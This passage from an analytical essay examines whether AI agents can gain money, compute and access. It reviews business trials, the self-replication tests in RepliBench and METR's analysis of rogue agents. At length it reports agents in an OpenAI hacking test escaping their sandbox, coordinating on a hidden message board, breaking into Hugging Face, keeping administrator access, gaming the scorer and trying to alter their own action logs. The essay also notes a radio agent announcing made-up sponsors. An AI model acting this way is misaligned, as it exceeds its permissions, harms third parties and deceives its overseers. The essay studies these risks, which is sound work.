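| GPT-5.6 Sol, repairing web pages | No replies to its first 20 messages | No audience |
| Meta's Muse | Slept for over 40 hours at a stretch | Poor execution |

Almost every agent slept for most of its time, and Muse slept for more than half of the trial. Sleeping is sensible while an agent waits for replies, though, because it saves computation.

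Nothing in these cases suggests that anyone studied an agent and outplayed it. Most of the platforms' refusals seem to have been automatic. The email services had set their limits in advance, and a bot check doesn't depend on what a particular visitor wants. These fixed rules worked as defences. To get past them lawfully, a business mainly needs three resources: a verified identity, working payment details and a record of good behaviour. An agent can't build that record in three days, however well it understands its opponents. The founder of a patients' forum, by contrast, agreed to post about the health app himself when the agent could not.

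Winning customers' attention is still a contest, because other sellers want it too. Suppose an agent spends $50 on advertising to people whom other sellers spend $49,950 to reach. If attention follows Tullock's formula, the agent gets 0.1% of it, or about one in every 1,000 purchases, even if the other sellers don't notice the agent.

Santa Picked Up, one of the Claude businesses in Andon Labs' trial, made four sales and lost $177. Its name suggests that it sold phone calls from Santa. Planet Money's *AI is coming for Santa's job* (2026) describes this market through Anne Gaskell, who has sold calls from human actors since 2004 and now faces many cheaper AI competitors. A new AI Santa business can charge less than Gaskell, but so can its AI rivals, and parents have no obvious reason to choose the newcomer.

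Some of the failures do involve a lack of very basic strategic skill. Anyone who imagined how a job seeker would react to three advertisements a day would have sent fewer. That requires only a rough model of people in general, the sort that helped Cicero in Diplomacy, rather than a model of any individual. Grok's customers did not start out as opponents, but its messages gave them a reason to warn others.

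Too few people visited for the trials to show much about whether the products were any good. If one visitor in 50 normally bought something, a business with 11 visitors would have an 80% chance of selling nothing. It would need about 150 visitors for a 95% chance of at least one sale.

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 in a simulated year of running a vending machine, according to Andon Labs, but made no money in either of Bottleneck Labs' real-money trials. This is partly because the simulated machine already has a location and customers come to it, so the agent doesn't have to find them.

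### A shop whose customers bargained

The agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) did have customers. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with employees over the company's chat program. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

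The shop lost money, partly through plain errors. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold cola for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

In other cases, customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, and some used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. When employees asked for cubes of tungsten, a dense and expensive metal, Claudius quoted prices without checking the cost and sold many at a loss. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made no sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

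Asking for a discount is a simple tactic, and Claudius could have resisted it with the fixed rule "never sell below cost", without judging anyone's motives. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, Claudius may have understood what its customers wanted and still given it to them. In that case, understanding them better would not have helped unless Claudius was also more willing to refuse them.

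### Rules fixed the old mistakes, and customers found new ones

The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, tested several such rules. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Its stock list always showed what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It also had better tools for searching the web and tracking customers.

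The shop expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin. Anthropic counted the required checks among the most effective changes. This is good evidence that routine can replace a lot of skill in ordinary trade, although the model also improved during this time and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

The rules helped less with requests that nobody had foreseen. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius was ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with each side compensating the other if the market price moved. Its research had found prices of up to $0.80, at which the shop would have owed the employee $60. Someone who asks for such a contract may well expect prices to rise, so this was again the problem of dealing with a better-informed party. In the end, a colleague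 pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

Other employees tried to buy gold bars for less than their market value. One told Claudius, without evidence, that an entire department had voted for a particular name for the business's new chief executive. Claudius accepted this, then confused choosing a name with choosing an executive and declared a member of staff head of the business. Anthropic's team had to take back control.

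The real chief executive was a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, meant to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so a copy of itself is a poor adviser for an agent trying to accumulate resources.

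Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* journalists try to exploit the system in their newsroom, and they found several ways to get things for free. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

These customers were attacking the shop for fun or for a story, so they tried harder than most shoppers would to win a free snack. Professional fraudsters would have far more reason to attack a business with millions of dollars. The shop did well with honest customers and took losses from determined ones, which fits the weak objection, that accumulation takes some adversarial skill.

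### Longer trials

Three days is too short to judge a business, and the agents' budgets were small, but the agents did not run out of money. The businesses in Andon Labs' December trial lost 18% of their combined starting capital, and Bottleneck Labs' seven agents spent 17% of theirs. More cash would probably not have helped, because the agents could not find a useful way to spend what they had.

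More time does not guarantee success either. Andon Labs also gave four models a radio station each and $20 to buy music, and told them to make the stations profitable. After about five months, none had built a lasting business, according to Webmasto's *Yapay zeka ajanları şimdi de radyo yayını yapıyor*. Google's Gemini sold one sponsorship for $45, while Grok announced sponsors it had made up. According to Antena 3's *Patru modele AI și-au făcut propriile posturi de radio*, the four stations earned a few hundred dollars in total, and the models spent all of it on more songs.

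Other trials have risked more money. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary on a software company's website, says that Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where a Claude-based agent manages two human employees and started with $100,000. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, so that money would cover only about 13 months' rent. Requiring the shop to cover its costs for all three years would be a much better test of whether an agent can keep what it earns, but the founders said they were not trying to maximise retail profits.

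The office vending machines have the longest record. Andon Labs had seven of them by August 2025, all in the offices of AI companies or related businesses (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent at Anthropic. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion and gave no figures for human shopkeepers. Even if he is right, the agent had a free location, helpers to carry the goods and people in the building who found it entertaining.

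The start-up trials need a human comparison too. Someone who opened a business on Monday morning with $1,000 and no followers would probably not have made a profit by Thursday afternoon. That person would face the same spam filters and established competitors, but could ask friends to be the first customers and would not have to earn $400 to cover three days of computing. A fair test would give newcomers with new accounts the same money and time as the agents, and run long enough for a typical business to get more than a handful of visitors.

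## Compute and system access: evaluations and incidents

In the three-day business trial, the experimenters paid for each agent's computation, roughly $400. An agent without a sponsor would have to find its own compute, and the machines' owners could refuse it access or shut it down. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems, which provided evidence from defenders who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

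### Who can refuse or revoke compute

An agent can buy compute, receive it from an owner who wants work done, or use other people's machines without permission.

| How the agent gets compute | Who can refuse it | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Buys it | The cloud provider, or the bank handling the payment | The provider, by closing the account |
| Receives it from its owner | The owner | The owner, by stopping the program |
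| Uses it without permission | Nobody, if the agent gets in unnoticed | The account's owner, the provider and their security teams |

One of a seller's main defences is a "know your customer" (KYC) check, which requires buyers to prove who they are, for example with official documents. An AI system has no such documents, and understanding the seller better would not help, as with the email limits that held up the business agents. A person or company could open an account for the system, but could also close it.

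The size of the purchase also matters. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory on those chips. If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) take up 5 terabytes, one copy needs eight such servers linked together. Fewer companies can supply eight linked servers than a single one, and they have more reason to ask who is buying. A smaller model would need fewer servers but would probably be less capable.

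### What models managed in tests

*RepliBench*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests whether AI models could copy themselves. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a secured system, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. The models tested could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and take weights from systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies in a robust and lasting way.

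According to the AI Security Institute, models did consistently well at obtaining compute, including navigating a provider's website. They did worse at installing themselves on the machines and keeping access. One of the difficult tasks requires an agent to place copies of itself across a network, each able to do the same.

The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but the scoring was generous because it counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would solve a task by this measure about 52% of the time. Failed attempts have little consequence in a test, but a real provider might close the account after the first suspicious one.

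Only some of the difficulties involved an opponent. Identity checks are meant to keep certain buyers out, but a copy of a model can also stop working because of faulty software. Low scores for lasting deployment are therefore weak evidence that models lack skill against defenders. Success in renting a machine is also weak evidence of what would happen once the seller became suspicious.

In results from the third quarter of 2025, the AI Security Institute found that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described the improvement in self-replication as fast. These results are about a year old, and current models would probably do better.

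### Whether rogue agents could pay their own way

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work autonomously, asked in 2024 whether agents outside human control could earn money, obtain compute and multiply. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, it found no decisive barriers to this happening at scale, and thought the agents might eventually do as much work as millions of people.

The analysis assumed that the agents would not need legal legitimacy. They could make money through fraud, for example by impersonating someone a company trusts and asking it for a payment. They could then get compute through sellers or channels that did not require a lawful business. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary, adds that METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such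 agents.

"No decisive barriers" is a weaker claim than "easy". If each copy of an agent needed compute costing $1 an hour, running a million copies for a year would cost about $8.8 billion. To earn that much from fraud, the agents would have to compete with existing criminals while banks and potential victims became more careful. Fraud depends on deception, so earning money this way takes some adversarial skill, which is consistent with the weak objection.

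Since 2024, the tests have shown models carrying out many of the technical steps, while the lawful businesses that agents started have mostly lost money. METR has also studied agents that don't have to get past a seller, because the companies they work in already provide the machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in the study. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

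### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used their compute for a test to break into another company. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability by having an agent use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

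According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They reached the internet and set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems, where they shared what they found. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

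Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI.

In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines or processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained passwords and other credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one such process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

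None of this required the agents to outwit Hugging Face's staff in real time, because the contest with people began only when the defenders responded. Until someone notices an intruder, the intruder faces software that follows fixed rules. The attack took a great deal of technical skill, but the agents could test ideas and share the results.

### How long the access lasted

The table shows how long the agents kept some of the things they gained.

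| What the agents gained | From | Until | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator access to a server that supplies software to OpenAI's agents | June 26 | July 5 | OpenAI took the server offline |
| Control of another customer's rented environment at Modal, a cloud provider | July 9 | July 13 | Hugging Face contacted Modal |
| Access to Hugging Face's internal systems | July 11 | July 13 | Hugging Face cut it off |
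| Administrator access to a group of OpenAI research servers | July 19 | July 20 | OpenAI removed the agents' access and began rebuilding the servers |

The agents communicated for much longer than they kept any of these resources. OpenAI traces the first note from one agent to others to May 12, 68 days before the alert that exposed the whole affair. The communication lasted this long partly because people at OpenAI saw parts of the activity without grasping their importance. In late May, one team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the message board, but they decided the test didn't need to stop.

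The leaders who handled the security response in early July still didn't understand what the board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings. The long delay is therefore better evidence of a slow response than of skilful concealment. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

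OpenAI was also slow to find out that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face had been investigating the same break-in from its side.

The lockout on July 13 was only one reason the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including some of the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They suspected that an outside process had ended these runs, but did not know what it was. The collapse still shows how much the agents depended on their owner's machines. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped running the main model, so its agents could no longer use any passwords they had.

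### What survived a loss

Removing the agents' access did not remove the abilities and habits that the main model had learned. When OpenAI rebuilt its software server in early July, it wiped the message board and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had a new board and were back on the internet. OpenAI notes that the main model had been in training while earlier agents were using such a board.

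Information also outlasted the agents that found it. The agent that started the main board in July passed its notes to a new agent with a larger compute budget, and the new agent assigned work to hundreds of others. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material left over from earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. The defenders had to find everything the agents had left behind, because one missed item was enough to let others back in.

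Even so, nobody has shown that the agents kept any of their main holdings once the defenders fully understood what had happened. On July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 places where they had stored messages. On July 29, it found another copy of a related model and shut it down. Cleanup took much longer than cutting off the main access, but the defenders could close accounts and rebuild servers without the agents' cooperation.

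### Whether staying hidden requires a model of the defender

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about automated security checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. They rarely reasoned about avoiding human attention. The clearest examples were agents that put harmless-looking descriptions on malicious files. One agent considered not sharing a method, partly because other agents' use of it might get the flaw fixed.

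Some agents didn't recognise the defenders' response. One lost access to a service, guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance, and decided to wait until it recovered. A human intruder would probably consider that someone might have noticed the break-in.

A fixed rule could partly replace a defender model. The July 4 outage, which led OpenAI to take its software server offline, happened because the agents used the server too heavily. The rule "don't overload a service you want to keep using" makes sense whoever is watching. But it is harder for 1,200 agents to follow than for one, because each gains from its own use while all share the risk of discovery. The agents invented a "hold" message to stop others from interfering with shared work, but some ignored it.

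The agents were also poor at deciding whom to trust. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Anyone who could write on the board might have misled such an agent. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing messages with digital keys, but at least one still acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The agents do not appear to have faced an opponent who tried to deceive them by posting false orders.

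This evidence may understate the agents' skill at hiding. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI models to read more than a thousand very long records, and they warned that these models made errors and might present the agents too favourably. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. More generally, published incidents include only those that somebody discovered, so agents that predicted their defenders well might never appear in such a report.

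The Decoder reports that, according to METR, agents at Anthropic also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Nobody can calculate how often a careless agent gets caught without knowing how many incidents went undiscovered.

### A detailed but mistaken opponent model

The agents did study one opponent closely, the automated scorer that would mark their work. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out the flags they were supposed to retrieve. But they had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

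OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks, so their days of further work did not raise their scores. An agent with no model of the scorer would have done better if it had simply submitted the answer. Overestimating an opponent's sophistication can backfire, as it can in rock-paper-scissors.

The scorer also explains some behaviour that looks like concealment. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to deceive the scorer and did not mention deceiving people. They had probably had far more practice with automated grading, which developers use widely in training, than with security teams.

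### Whether the agents were accumulating

Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
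| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, but they found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something useful. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was finding out what it could do. OpenAI likewise describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access and information that might help the group.

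This is close to option-preserving accumulation, and the reports contain no sign that the agents planned a takeover. The agents had strong technical abilities, but their attempts to avoid discovery were mostly short-sighted. This shows that agents can obtain valuable contested resources with little understanding of the people defending them, which counts against the strong objection, at least for gaining access.

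The case is weaker evidence about accumulation over a longer period. Most of the agents were trying to pass a particular test, which is a much narrower aim than preparing for many possible futures. They also started with unusually large resources, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and given some of them enough compute to run for days. OpenAI lists several ways the agents used the environment they controlled at Modal, such as passing on requests and publishing results, but none of these involved running another copy of a model.
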